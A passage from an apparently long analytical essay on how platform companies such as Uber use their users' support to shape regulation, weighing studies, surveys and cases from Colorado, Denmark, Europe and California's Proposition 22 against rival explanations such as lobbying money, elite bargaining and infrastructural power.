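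Wen and colleagues tried to address this with an instrument, a factor that makes a campaign more likely but has no other connection to the outcome. They chose protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb and Uber both grew quickly in big cities and met similar resistance at about the same time, so host protests helped predict where Uber would campaign. Airbnb wanted different bills, which went through different committees, so the hosts' protests should not have changed ride-hailing law directly.

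Wen and colleagues first estimated how likely a campaign was in each state-year from the host protests and the state's other characteristics. They then added the residual, the part of campaigning that this estimate did not explain, to the main models to account for unmeasured reasons for campaigning. The residual predicted both outcomes, a sign that Uber did not choose states at random.

The correction may fail because states hostile to one platform may well be hostile to the other. A legislature that distrusts technology companies, or listens closely to unions, could provoke protests by Airbnb's hosts and also write strict rules for Uber. Its general attitude would then link the protests to ride-hailing law. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the two industries' fortunes may be linked and say they "do not make causal claims", although elsewhere they write of campaigns increasing strictness.

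The lobbying results need at least as much caution, because Wen and colleagues did not use an instrumental variable for them. Uber may have hired more lobbyists where it already expected a favorable response, which would make lobbying look more effective than it was.

The number of campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues think Uber may have learned that rallying users had a downside. A simpler explanation is that most states had passed a ride-hailing law by 2017, leaving little to petition for. Lobbyists remained useful for defending those laws and shaping the next ones.

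Uber was still campaigning through its users in 2025, when it used a pop-up message in its app to ask Colorado riders to oppose a bill on rider safety. It also threatened to leave the state if the bill became law. The bill passed with the support of 80 of the 100 legislators, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, according to Westword's *After Vetoing Rideshare Safety Bill Last Year, Colorado Governor Changes Tune*. The bill's sponsors tried again in 2026 without a provision that would have let victimised riders sue. By then two federal juries had found Uber liable for sexual assaults by its drivers in other states.

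The second time, the companies asked for changes but did not oppose the bill, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). Polis signed it in June, and companies must now investigate riders' complaints within seven business days or face penalties (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Uber's earlier resistance had delayed new rules by about a year and helped it avoid the provision on lawsuits. The riders' messages had not stopped the legislature, and the governor may have been more worried about Uber leaving than about the riders who wrote in.

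### Keeping the service without accepting its terms

These results suggest that the alliance between consumers and platforms has limits. Riders helped the service survive but did not support the safety rules the company preferred. In Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists*, Lori Yue, who co-wrote the study, advises business leaders to be "really mindful of user interest alignment".

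Uber nevertheless got better terms than the strictness score suggests, because the score covers only four rules. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Some state laws also exempted the companies from employers' obligations, such as paying the minimum wage or contributing to unemployment insurance. Wen and colleagues left drivers' employment status out of their score, partly because they believed it had entered the debate only in 2018. But Borkholder and colleagues had already found provisions on drivers' status in earlier laws, and could find no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida or Texas at which anyone raised the issue.

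That looks like Culpepper's quiet politics. Riders were asked to save Uber, but the same laws could also settle, with little public attention, whether drivers were employees. It also supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion that what people call platform power may owe less to mobilising the public than to expensive work behind the scenes.

Their conclusion is harder to apply to anticipatory deference, because they measured only active campaigns. If a state's legislators were afraid to challenge Uber, they would have passed a lenient law without any petition, and the state would appear in the data as one where Uber succeeded without its users' help.

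The effects of lobbying and popularity are also hard to separate. A lobbyist for a service that half the legislator's constituents use has an easier job than a lobbyist for a company nobody has heard of, even if neither mentions the users. Wen and colleagues adjusted for each state's population and income, but not for how many residents used Uber, so their results cannot show how much of the lobbyists' success came from Uber's riders.

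## When users stop siding with the firm

Uber's riders wanted to keep the service, even where they may also have wanted stricter checks on its drivers. Users can turn against a company much more sharply. Culpepper and Thelen explain when this happens using the idea of a permissive consensus, which they borrow from research on the European Union.

### A consensus borrowed from Europe

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks used the idea to describe how Europeans once felt about European integration. Most people in the member states broadly favoured it, which gave their leaders some freedom to agree new treaties without worrying much about voters. This changed after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set out the path to the euro. Countries that adopted the currency would give up their own monetary policy and accept limits on public spending and borrowing, issues that national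 parties fought elections over. People who had thought of Europe as a larger market with cheaper goods began to see it as a limit on what their own governments could do for them.

Culpepper and Thelen think the largest platforms benefit from a similar mood. Users enjoy a cheap or free service and are content to leave the company alone, although they know it does not always act in their interests. This claim assumes less attachment from users than some of their other claims do. Politicians may leave Amazon alone as long as people have no particular reason to object to it, even if they don't love it.

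The consensus can break when an issue sets users' interests against the company's. Someone who discovers that a free app has been selling her location has a selfish reason to want a rule against it. It can also break when an issue leads people to think as citizens. A Facebook user who never sees a false news story may still want somebody to deal with false news, because other people's votes affect her too.

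Real disputes often do both at once. The idea of a citizen identity also risks circular reasoning again. If the only evidence that people were thinking as citizens is that they turned against the company, the explanation can never be proved wrong. Experiments can help because the researcher decides who will think as a consumer before asking anyone's opinion.

### Reminding people that they are consumers

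Culpepper and Thelen rely mainly on two sets of experiments, neither of which is about regulating platforms. Both use priming, which means reminding people of one of their roles and then checking whether their answers change.

The first set is about trade. For *Explaining Mass Support for Agricultural Protectionism*, Naoi and Kume (2011) surveyed 1,200 Japanese adults online in the first week of December 2008, during the financial crisis. They showed 400 people photographs of an office, a car factory and a rice field, to make them think about work. Another 400 saw a supermarket, an electronics shop and a clothes shop, and the last 400 saw no photographs. Everyone then answered questions about imports.

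*Workers or Consumers?* (Naoi and Kume, 2015) reports that people thinking as consumers were much more supportive of free trade, particularly if they had insecure jobs. Culpepper and Thelen put the increase at up to 9%. But according to the slides for Naoi and Kume's talk on the 2008 survey, *Free Trade Producers, Protectionist Consumers?*, the photographs of shops raised support for imports in general but didn't change views about food imports, outsourcing or foreign workers. They also made no difference when people had to say whether imports were good because they made goods cheaper or bad because they threatened jobs.

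Thinking about work had a clearer effect on attitudes to food imports. It raised opposition by 9 percentage points overall, and by more among people who said they would struggle to find another job at the same pay. In that group, 49.8% of those who saw no photographs took the protectionist side, compared with 64.2% of those who saw photographs of workplaces, even though cheaper food would have helped them. Naoi and Kume think these people projected their own insecurity onto farmers.

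This experiment therefore compares consumers with workers, not citizens. It also suggests that Culpepper and Thelen's pair of identities, consumer and citizen, omits the worker. An Amazon customer worried about her own job might side with the company's warehouse staff because she can imagine being one of them, without giving much thought to the public interest.

The other set of experiments, in *Cuing consumerism* (Bauer, Wilkie and colleagues, 2012), does compare consumers with citizens, but in only one of the four. All four were small, with between 50 and 77 participants each. For the comparison, 58 students did the same computer task, headed either "Consumer Reaction Study" or "Citizen Reaction Study". They pressed buttons to move words towards or away from their own name, and a quicker move towards the name suggested a more favourable reaction to the word. The "consumers" reacted more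 favourably than the "citizens" to words such as *wealth*, *success* and *power*.

However, the two groups did not differ significantly in their reactions to words such as *equality* and *helpful*. The theory of platform power depends on people becoming more public-spirited when they think as citizens, and this experiment found no sign of that. It also had no neutral group, so the difference over *wealth* could mean that the word "consumer" made people more materialistic or that "citizen" made them less so.

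In another of the four, 77 people recruited online imagined sharing a well with three others during a drought. When the instructions called everyone "consumers" instead of "individuals", participants felt less responsible for solving the problem and trusted the others less to save water (an average of 4.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33). *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 6,608 people and found a difference in trust in the same direction, but of 0.18 points instead of 1.25, so the wording apparently affects trust only slightly.

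In a more political study, Goode, Cotte and Thomson found that treating survey participants as consumers or as citizens influenced how they intended to vote in the 2012 American presidential election. Choosing a president is still quite different from deciding whether to limit Uber.

Ferroni (2025) registered a larger American experiment, *Worker vs Consumer*, with a planned sample of 3,000 people. A third would first write for a minute about what they enjoy in their work, and another third about things they enjoy buying. The registry lists no results or paper. The planned questions cover inflation, trade, immigration and redistribution but not platforms, and this experiment too compares consumers with workers.

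There is reasonable evidence that people have these different identities, but none that switching between them changes opinions about a technology company. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking some people to write about what they owe their community and others to write about their favourite apps, then asking everyone about the same privacy rule. Until someone does, the case for the citizen identity rests mostly on a few political episodes.

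### Two scandals and two privacy laws

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that American and British intelligence agencies had been gathering people's data through companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

The European Parliament was already far along in drafting what became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data. Companies had lobbied hard over the draft, but the public had paid little attention to it. Culpepper and Thelen, drawing on research by Rossi, show that the leaks immediately brought the draft more attention in the largest newspapers of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. People who had thought of the platforms as harmless ways to share information now saw them as helping governments spy. Culpepper and Thelen conclude that the outrage helped strengthen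 the law considerably.

Similarly, according to a review in the British magazine Prospect, the version that took effect in May 2018 disappointed privacy campaigners in some respects but was much better than they could have expected just before the leaks.

Snowden's disclosures gave Europeans reason to turn against the companies because their own messages were at risk, and many also objected to mass surveillance on principle. But the GDPR was also an easy case for legislators. It did not threaten to take Google away from anyone, so voters had little to lose. And because the companies were American, European politicians could present the law as protection against foreign businesses and spies.

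The second scandal broke in 2018, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy with links to prominent Republicans that had used data deceptively obtained from Facebook to build profiles of American voters. In a poll soon afterwards, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, while 5% named Google, which came second. Within months California passed a sweeping online privacy law with strong support from both parties. The bill went "from draft to law in one week".

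Culpepper and Thelen treat the law as an early result of the scandal, which alienated users from Facebook. The scandal probably helped, but it does not explain the one-week timetable. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put his own privacy measure on the November ballot, and he agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a law by a deadline in late June. Legislators therefore had to choose between writing a law themselves and leaving the decision to voters. The scandal made voters more likely to approve Mactaggart's measure, which gave legislators a stronger reason to act.

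The poll also complicates Culpepper and Thelen's prediction that a platform company will lose regulatory battles once it loses consumers' confidence. The public's distrust was directed almost entirely at Facebook, but the California law also applied to Google and Amazon, which had kept their users' trust. A popular platform may therefore have reason to worry about other companies' scandals.

In both Europe and California, a proposal already existed when the scandal broke. Angry users can make it politically risky for legislators to block or weaken such a proposal. They are less likely to write one themselves, and by the time legislators have drafted a law from scratch, the public may have lost interest.

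### Uber as a tax problem

Denmark is a better test of the citizen identity, because the argument there was about public finances and had little to do with how Uber treated its riders.

Uber faced angry taxi companies almost everywhere. In the United States, it presented the fight as innovation against a lazy local monopoly. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber might be cheap because its drivers were evading tax, which won over the tax authorities, the unions and most political parties. Denmark pays for universal benefits largely through taxation, so the unions could argue that untaxed rides threatened everybody's welfare state.

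Denmark's largest union, 3F, hired a public relations firm to make humorous videos criticizing Uber. A well-known comic actor played "Poul Uberman", who praised Uber's service until colleagues, or his mother-in-law in her nursing home, pointed out the harm it was doing to public services. The videos had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber withdrew from Denmark in 2017.

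In Culpepper and Thelen's reading, the unions won because they spoke to voters as taxpayers rather than passengers. The case is stronger evidence than the two privacy laws in that Danes lost a service, but weaker in that Culpepper and Thelen do not show how many Danes used Uber or would have missed it. Uber met a united opposition and left within a few years, so it may never have had platform power in Denmark. View counts are also poor evidence that the videos changed minds, since people may have watched them twice or already agreed with them.

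The campaign also took organisation and money. A union with its own reasons for opposing Uber paid professionals to persuade Danish riders to think as citizens, much as Uber paid professionals to win New Yorkers to its side. The same argument might have had no sponsor where unions are weaker, or no audience where people expect less from the state.

Riders also didn't have to accept any blame over tax, whereas Amazon's shoppers have to accept some when they think about warehouse conditions. A rider who hears that Uber drivers are evading tax can feel cheated instead of guilty.

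### What Americans say about regulating platforms

These cases rest on the assumption that users normally oppose regulation. Culpepper and Thelen support it with a Pew Research Center survey of 4,734 American adults from early 2018. Only 39% thought the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information, while 56% thought technology companies should. Culpepper and Thelen see this as a striking preference for letting the companies regulate themselves.

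That reading goes too far, because the survey was about false news and free speech. Americans may dislike the idea of officials deciding what is true and still want officials to regulate how Facebook handles their data. Respondents also answered separate questions about the government and the companies, so they did not have to choose between them.

Two later surveys asked more directly about regulating platforms, though both sponsors had a view on the subject. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that favours stronger competition policy, surveyed 3,219 American adults in July 2020. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 2,880 likely voters in April 2026 and reported the results in *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026).

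| Survey | Proposal | Cost mentioned in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018 | Government restricts false information online | Less freedom of information | 39% in favour |
| Pew, 2018 | Technology companies restrict it | Less freedom of information | 56% in favour |
| Consumer Reports, 2020 | Stronger government action on platforms' harmful conduct | None | 60% in favour |
| Consumer Reports, 2020 | Platforms make it easier to switch without losing data | None | 61% in favour |
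| Consumer Reports, 2020 | Government breaks up large platforms | None | 35% in favour |
| NetChoice, 2026 | United States adopts European rules | Losing convenient features | 56% opposed |

People seem to like regulation until someone tells them they will lose something by it. Consumer Reports told respondents that large platforms might be hurting consumers, then asked about action to "discipline and mitigate potentially harmful conduct", which is hard to oppose. NetChoice asked about European rules "if it means losing convenient features on their devices". Although that wording makes the rules hard to support, 44% did not say they were opposed.

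The low support for break-ups is more informative, because Consumer Reports did not mention any drawbacks. Some people may have worked out on their own that splitting up Google or Amazon could make the service worse. Although 35% supported break-ups, many of the others had no view either way, and every proposal in the survey had more supporters than opponents.

Consumer Reports also ran an online discussion with 34 people, who read arguments for and against breaking up the companies, including the risk of fewer or worse products. About a third wanted break-ups, a third did not and a third could not decide. After reading that platforms might have a right to design their technology as they liked, the group was less enthusiastic than the survey's respondents about making platforms let users move their data. The group is too small to represent the country, but its answers suggest that a brief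 counterargument can weaken support for these measures.

In the main survey, support for every proposal rose with age. Culpepper and Thelen had suggested that young people with little money might be warier than older, richer customers of rules that could raise prices. The result fits that idea, but younger people may simply be more used to the platforms.

NetChoice reports that only 13% of voters thought breaking up large American companies should be a top priority for the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. This is consistent with the 35% in the earlier survey, since many people support policies they don't consider a top priority. But it suggests that a politician who ignored the idea would disappoint few voters.

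These surveys differ in date, sample and subject as well as wording, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much mentioning a lost feature matters. Researchers could measure this in a single survey by describing the same rule to everyone and telling half of them that it would slow their searches. Still, the pattern explains why Uber put empty maps in its app. A company doesn't need to turn people against regulation in general if it can convince them that a particular rule will take something away from them.

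### Harm, unfairness and national loyalty

An experiment on antitrust enforcement gives a better idea of what turns people against a large company. In their working paper *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?*, which they summarised in 2026, Perez-Truglia and Yusof randomly assigned 4,016 Americans to read about one of five real cases. The defendants were Google, Meta (Facebook's owner), Apple, the concert company Live Nation and the eyewear company Luxottica.

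Some participants then read nothing more. The others also read either the company's market share, an argument that its dominance harmed consumers, an argument that it had competed unfairly, or an account of a scandal unrelated to competition, such as allegations of sexual misconduct by its executives. Perez-Truglia and Yusof asked whether participants sided with whoever was suing the company and whether they supported remedies such as a break-up, and asked again a month later. They measured each change in standard deviations, that is, relative to the usual spread of answers.

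Telling participants the companies' market shares had little or no effect, even though the shares ranged from 60% to 84% and participants believed the figures. This would be expected under a permissive consensus, in which people do not mind a company being dominant as long as it treats them well.

Information about harm to consumers moved people towards the plaintiff by 0.45 standard deviations and towards remedies by 0.28. It also made people more favourable to strong antitrust enforcement in general, and it was the only information that still had a clear effect on both measures after a month. The argument about unfair competition had slightly larger effects at first (0.48 and 0.33), but they were narrower and faded sooner. The scandals made people side against the company, but that effect had mostly faded after a month.

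These results support the first of Culpepper and Thelen's two routes more than the second. People turned against the companies for longest when they learned that their own interests as consumers were at stake. Learning about unfair treatment of competitors, which is closer to a citizen's concern, also turned people against the companies, but not for as long. The scandals in the experiment were a poor match for Cambridge Analytica, though, because an executive's misconduct does not affect users, unlike the misuse of their data. Participants also faced no threat of losing a service, so the experiment cannot show whether a loyal Google user would still want a remedy that made searching less convenient.

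Thinking as a citizen can even help a company. *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy* (Brutger and Pond, 2025) reports a survey experiment on how foreign competition affects Americans' views of antitrust law. Participants were especially concerned that the United States might be at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Highly nationalistic participants became more supportive of strong antitrust laws when they heard that the government often used them against foreign companies, while the least nationalistic became less supportive.

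An American who thinks about the national interest might therefore want to protect Google from regulators, in case a Chinese competitor benefits. Technology companies seem to know this. NetChoice also asked in its poll whether national security was stronger when the world's leading technology was American, and 80% of respondents agreed. An appeal to citizens worked against Uber in Denmark because Uber was foreign and the welfare state was Danish, but a similar appeal could help or hurt the platforms in the United States, where most of them are American.

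### How long the anger lasts

Culpepper and Thelen end their 2019 article doubting that consumers can restrain platforms for long. Consumers are not organised, and the aftermath of the Snowden leaks suggests to them that people get angry but "have short memories". They therefore look to insulated venues, such as courts and competition authorities, for a lasting check.

The month-long follow-up by Perez-Truglia and Yusof partly supports the view that people forget quickly, since the effect of general bad publicity soon faded but the effect of evidence of harm did not. Facebook's steep fall in YouGov's brand ranking is harder to reconcile with that view, because people's opinion of the company had still not recovered years after Cambridge Analytica. Some of that decline may have other causes, however, and people can keep disliking a company long after they stop wanting to do anything about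 it.

Culpepper has since become more hopeful about what public anger can achieve. In *Billionaire Backlash*, which draws on a decade of research, Culpepper and Lee (2026) argue that corporate scandals are one of the few things that can weaken big companies' influence over government. According to Prospect's summary, lobbying usually defeats public opinion, but a scandal can turn "latent opinion" into outrage, making it temporarily too embarrassing for the companies' allies in the legislature to stand in the way. An earlier article on financial scandals by Culpepper, Jung and Lee likewise noted that such events can overcome seemingly immovable opposition to regulation.

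The idea of latent opinion changes the theory of platform power. In an interview for the Kellogg Institute, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, Culpepper said that scandals reveal opinions people already hold about regulating the economy. If so, many users already favoured regulating platforms but did not press for it. The Consumer Reports survey fits this reading, since nearly everyone in it already believed that platforms tracked them on other companies' websites, and six in ten wanted stronger government action. Politicians who held back from regulating would then have been responding to hostility that mostly did not exist, except towards rules that threatened the service.

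The later work has its own selection problem, because scandals that led to a law are easier to remember. Lee acknowledged in an interview with Simon for a Harvard publication that some scandals fade without producing a law. To know how much a scandal raises the chance of a law passing, one would have to count those too, along with the laws that passed without a scandal.

Courts and competition authorities are less separate from public opinion than the 2019 article implies. Perez-Truglia and Yusof point out that jurors sometimes decide private antitrust cases in the United States. Presidents choose the heads of the two antitrust agencies, and elected officials set the agencies' budgets. An agency can ignore a platform's users in a single case, but over twenty years it needs politicians willing to appoint and fund people who will bring such cases.

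Public anger can also come first and enforcement later. The outrage over Snowden's revelations did not have to last until 2018, because by then Europe had a law that regulators could enforce whether or not the public still cared. But companies can keep lobbying to soften a law after press coverage fades, and they are good at this kind of quiet politics.

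## How much of the influence comes from users

A company that is good at quiet politics may not need its users much. Uber's victories could also be due to the money it spent, the weakness of its opponents, deals among organised interests, or the reliance of governments and other businesses on platforms. Most cases probably involve some of each, but the explanations have different implications for which companies win, and where.

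### Money

*The Bully's Playbook* (2024) attributes Uber's and Lyft's success in state legislatures to aggressive lobbying and "a flood of corporate money". It was published by NELP, one of the workers' rights groups that had earlier counted Uber's lobbyists. The report describes customers mainly as people the companies misled into helping them. If this account is right, a company should win where it outspends its opponents, whether or not people like its service.

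Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*, doubts that lobbying decides these contests. In the years after 2014, Google raised its lobbying spending in Brussels by 240% and Facebook by 150%, yet the EU became the world leader in regulating technology companies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies have the most reason to lobby when they expect strict rules, and the rules might have been stricter if they had spent less.

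Austin is a better counterexample, because Uber and Lyft lost there despite an expensive ballot campaign. But they also had many riders in Austin, so the defeat counts against a simple version of platform power too. Money may matter more for the terms on which a company operates, since lobbying was associated with more lenient rules in the comparison of American states.

### Opponents and institutions

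Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, asked why Uber was received so differently in the United States, Germany and Sweden. She interviewed the interest groups involved and coded 631 newspaper articles, published up to June 2016, for the issues and actors they mentioned. City governments were the most prominent actors in the United States, appearing in 28% of articles. In Germany, the most prominent was the taxi industry (58%). In Sweden, it was the national government (36%), followed by the tax authorities (28%).

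German taxi companies had national associations that could act quickly. By September 2014 they had won a nationwide injunction against Uber, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban the following March. Few drivers signed up while the service was being challenged, so even in Munich riders faced long waits. Uber therefore never gained the kind of following among riders that it used against American city councils.

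Sweden had abolished limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so Uber entered easily, and the dispute there was over tax. Fares went through Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, so Swedish officials had no record of what drivers earned. Drivers had to carry taximeters, but typically set them to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however far they drove. Taxi companies, unions and the tax authorities appealed to Swedes as taxpayers, much as the Danish unions did. Uber dropped its service using unlicensed drivers, but a government commission proposed letting licensed ones continue, with new equipment to report their fares.

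On this account, the outcome depends on which issue a company stirs up and who can organise around it. These factors explain the Swedish compromise better than the number of riders does. Thelen also considers whether politicians listen more to consumers in winner-takes-all elections than under proportional representation. That would fit a theory that politicians act out of fear of voters, but Germany and Sweden both use proportional representation and treated Uber quite differently.

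Newspaper counts measure who appeared in the news, which is not always who influenced the outcome, and a comparison of three countries can't control for all the other differences between them. Uber had so few riders in Germany that the German case doesn't show that riders' support is unimportant. In a 2019 lecture reported by STIAS (2019), a South African research institute, Thelen said that countries have to regulate Uber quickly or win consumers over, because a large and loyal user base is hard to overcome. Institutions may therefore determine whether a company acquires platform power, and platform power may explain why late regulation is difficult.

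### Deals among organised interests

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* calls the American pattern "challenger capture". Uber ignored the taxi rules, then got legislators to write separate rules for it, leaving the old ones in place for taxis. Riders and drivers took part mostly through surrogates, including Uber itself, while elites did the real bargaining.

Drivers' experience shows what can go wrong when others represent a group's interests. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) describes a deal in New York between Uber and a drivers' guild set up by the machinists' union. Uber agreed to a grievance procedure and to discuss benefits, and the guild promised not to challenge the drivers' status as independent contractors. Lawyers who brought class actions on drivers' behalf had a financial incentive to settle before any court decided whether the drivers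 were employees. By 2017 six states had passed laws declaring that drivers were contractors.

Alaska's workers' compensation board fined Uber $71,000 for treating drivers as contractors, and Uber left the state. Two years later the legislature exempted the company from the workers' compensation rules, and it came back. Uber had no current riders in Alaska when it won the exemption, so this looks like a bargain with legislators. But the legislators may have known that their constituents wanted the service, and Uber's absence would have made that demand more obvious.

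If elites settle these disputes among themselves, riders should get what they want only when it suits Uber or another organised group. Drivers' contractor status fits this prediction well, since Uber cared a great deal about it and most riders probably never thought about it. The stricter safety rules in states where Uber rallied its riders fit less well, unless taxi companies were responsible for them.

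### Infrastructure that others need

Infrastructural power is the influence a company has because other businesses, workers and public bodies need the systems it controls. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) refers to some seventy services of this kind, including search engines, app stores, cloud computing and payment systems. Many schools, for example, use Google's laptops and software for lessons and administration. A ministry that can't easily move its records off a company's servers might avoid a quarrel with that company even if voters had never heard of it.

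That is the clearest difference from platform power, which requires a public following. But van Dijck and colleagues propose a way of thinking about regulation and do not test whether dependence makes governments lenient. Their main example suggests otherwise. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over the apps it made phone manufacturers install, when Google handled about 90% of searches in Europe. The Commission is insulated from public pressure, so the fine is roughly what Culpepper and Thelen would expect.

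Kemmerling and Trampusch argue in *Digital power resources (DPR)* that data, digital technology and digital infrastructure give companies in many industries, not just platforms, new sources of power. They propose ways to measure these sources in a sample of 120 large firms. If they are right, a manufacturer with valuable data could gain influence without any loyal users.

Valdez applies the concept of infrastructural power to Uber. She fairly criticizes Culpepper and Thelen for considering only consumers, when drivers, merchants and public agencies also depend on platforms. She also says that they look only at places where platforms had been allowed to flourish, but this overlooks their discussion of Denmark and of Free Basics in India.

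Her own evidence comes from New York, Madrid and Berlin. New York did not limit the number of hired cars other than taxis, so Uber grew fast. Madrid allowed one hired-car licence for every 30 taxis, and Uber never carried more than a tenth of passengers there. Berlin required hired cars to return to base after each trip, and Uber ended up mostly taking bookings for ordinary taxis. Neither Madrid nor Berlin relaxed its rules in any important way. Valdez concludes that strict rules kept Uber too small to change them. But a city with few Uber cars also has few riders who would object to strict rules, so platform power predicts the same result.

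New York is harder for both theories to explain. Uber had about 20,000 cars there in 2015, when it defeated the proposed limit on its growth. By early 2018 it had roughly 67,000 and provided more rides than the yellow taxis. That year the city froze new licences and set minimum pay for drivers of about $17 an hour, although Uber spent almost $1 million on lobbying. If influence grew with the number of riders, Uber should have won more easily in 2018 than in 2015.

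Valdez argues that the city turned Uber's infrastructural power against it by stressing the harm to drivers who depended on the company. This may be what happened, but if infrastructural power can explain both a victory and a defeat, it can't be used to predict which will occur. A simpler explanation is that so many cars were already on the road that a freeze threatened riders much less than it would have in 2015.

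### Proposition 22

California's vote on Proposition 22 combined these explanations. AB 5, a state law that took effect in January 2020, made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers from the law and give them a more limited set of benefits instead.

The companies spent more than $200 million, then a record for a California ballot measure. Their opponents, mainly unions, spent about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59% of the vote, or about 10 million votes to 7 million. The companies spent roughly $20 for each vote they won, a tenth of what Uber and Lyft had paid per vote in Austin.

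The companies could also reach voters through their own apps, which the unions could not pay to do. Uber used its app to warn riders that fares and waiting times would rise if the measure failed, and to show drivers messages in favour of it. Some drivers sued, saying the company was pressuring them, but a judge declined to stop the messages.

In the interview with Good Authority, shortly before the vote, Thelen said she saw Proposition 22 as an attempt to get around existing law by appealing directly to the public. She thought this was easy in the United States because unions were weak, regulation was fragmented, competition law favoured low prices over labour standards, and investors were willing to fund years of losses and expensive political fights. Consumers, she said, find themselves "sucked into a tacit alliance against labor". In her account, the influence comes from both investors,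 who pay for the appeal, and users, who respond to it.

That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much users contributed to the result. The companies won by about 3 million votes, so the measure would have failed if about 1.5 million of its supporters had voted against it. If loyalty to the apps changed fewer votes than that, the companies would have won without it.

Some evidence suggests that loyalty had little effect. San Francisco, where Uber started and ride-hailing is common, voted against the measure. But the city is also very left-wing, so its riders may have liked Uber and still sided with the unions. Much of the companies' advertising was also about drivers who wanted to keep their flexible hours, so some people may have voted yes for the drivers' sake rather than to keep their own rides cheap.

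The defeat of another expensive ballot measure is some evidence that the influence comes from users. In 2022 DraftKings, FanDuel and other betting companies spent about $170 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised online sports betting in California. More than 80% of voters rejected it. The companies could not warn Californians that they were about to lose a service, because the state had never allowed it. But Native American tribes with casinos spent even more to defeat the measure, whereas the ride-hailing companies outspent their opponents ten to one. The comparison shows that spending $170 million does not guarantee a win, but it does not settle whether the ride-hailing companies won because of their users or their spending.

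The legislature had passed AB 5 in a state full of Uber riders, so politicians were not deferring to the companies before the vote. The vote also did not end the argument over drivers' rights. *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford thesis, reports that recent laws have given hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. California passed one in 2025 as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies had to carry. Unions, companies and legislators negotiated that deal without a public vote, as one would expect from the elite bargaining account.

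### Banks and tobacco companies did it too

Businesses recruited their customers for political campaigns long before smartphones. In 1982 Congress required American banks to withhold tax from the interest they paid to savers. The banks urged their customers to object, and millions of letters and postcards arrived in Washington. Congress repealed the rule the next year, although President Ronald Reagan opposed the repeal. In the 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris funded the National Smokers Alliance, which recruited smokers to fight restrictions on smoking.

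The banks' example suggests that platform power is not new. They had enormous numbers of customers who relied on them, voted locally and received mail from them every month. Savers could be angry about the tax whether or not they liked their bank, so a threatened loss and an easy way to complain may be enough to give a company political influence, without the affection that Culpepper and Thelen consider so important.

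The usual reply is that platforms can reach their customers more cheaply and precisely than other companies can. If a bank paid 50 cents to post each leaflet, reaching a million customers would cost $500,000, and many would throw the leaflet away. An app message costs almost nothing, can be sent only to people in one councillor's district, and can appear just when they are trying to get home. In a doctoral thesis on business power, Kemmerling (2024) likewise finds that owning the infrastructure gives platforms unusual reach, frequent contact with users and the ability to target them.

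But he also finds that these advantages are not enough by themselves. In disputes over copyright law, Twitter users initially described the issue much as the platforms did, but the platforms still had to reframe the debate and draw attention to it before they could mobilise the wider public. They succeeded only where opponents lacked a strong competing argument and people were following the same public debate.

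Kemmerling concludes that companies have to actively create the consumer-platform alliance. This makes the alliance look more like instrumental power with better tools than like an influence companies have without trying.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that certain results should be rare:

| Explanation | When a company should get its way | What would count against it |
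|---|---|---|
| Platform power | Many local voters rely on the service and like it | It keeps winning after users lose confidence in it |
| Money | It outspends its opponents | It often loses despite spending far more |
| Institutions and coalitions | Its opponents are divided or slow to act | It beats a united national opposition |
| Elite bargaining | A deal suits the organised interests | Users win terms that no organised group wanted |
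| Infrastructural power | Governments and other businesses need its systems | Governments are just as strict with companies they depend on |

Researchers would learn most from comparing companies that differ in only one of these respects. YIP Institute's *Big Tech on the Ballot* contrasts California's ride-hailing companies, which succeeded, with the state's fast-food chains, which had to make large concessions to their workers. Both industries had money and millions of customers, but a fast-food meal is easier to replace than a late-night ride home. The contrast is only suggestive, because the chains made a deal with the unions and never tested their popularity in a vote.

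Amazon would allow a cleaner comparison because it runs both a shop for consumers and a cloud computing business for governments and other companies, and its lobbying budget could support either. If legislators were consistently more reluctant to regulate the shop, fear of consumers would be a good explanation. If they were more reluctant to regulate the cloud business, infrastructural power would be a better one. The comparison would need rules of similar cost, which might be hard to find.

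Resort towns and cities with many foreign residents can help show whether Uber users' votes influence politicians. Foreign residents may use Uber every day but can't vote in the elections that decide how the state regulates it. If politicians mainly care about keeping transport running, users' inability to vote should make little difference to how they treat Uber.

Uber could have measured the effect of its 2020 warnings about Proposition 22 by showing them only in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official results there with those elsewhere. The test would have cost very little, but Uber would have had no obvious reason to publish the findings.

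## Whether people become attached to AI assistants in the same way

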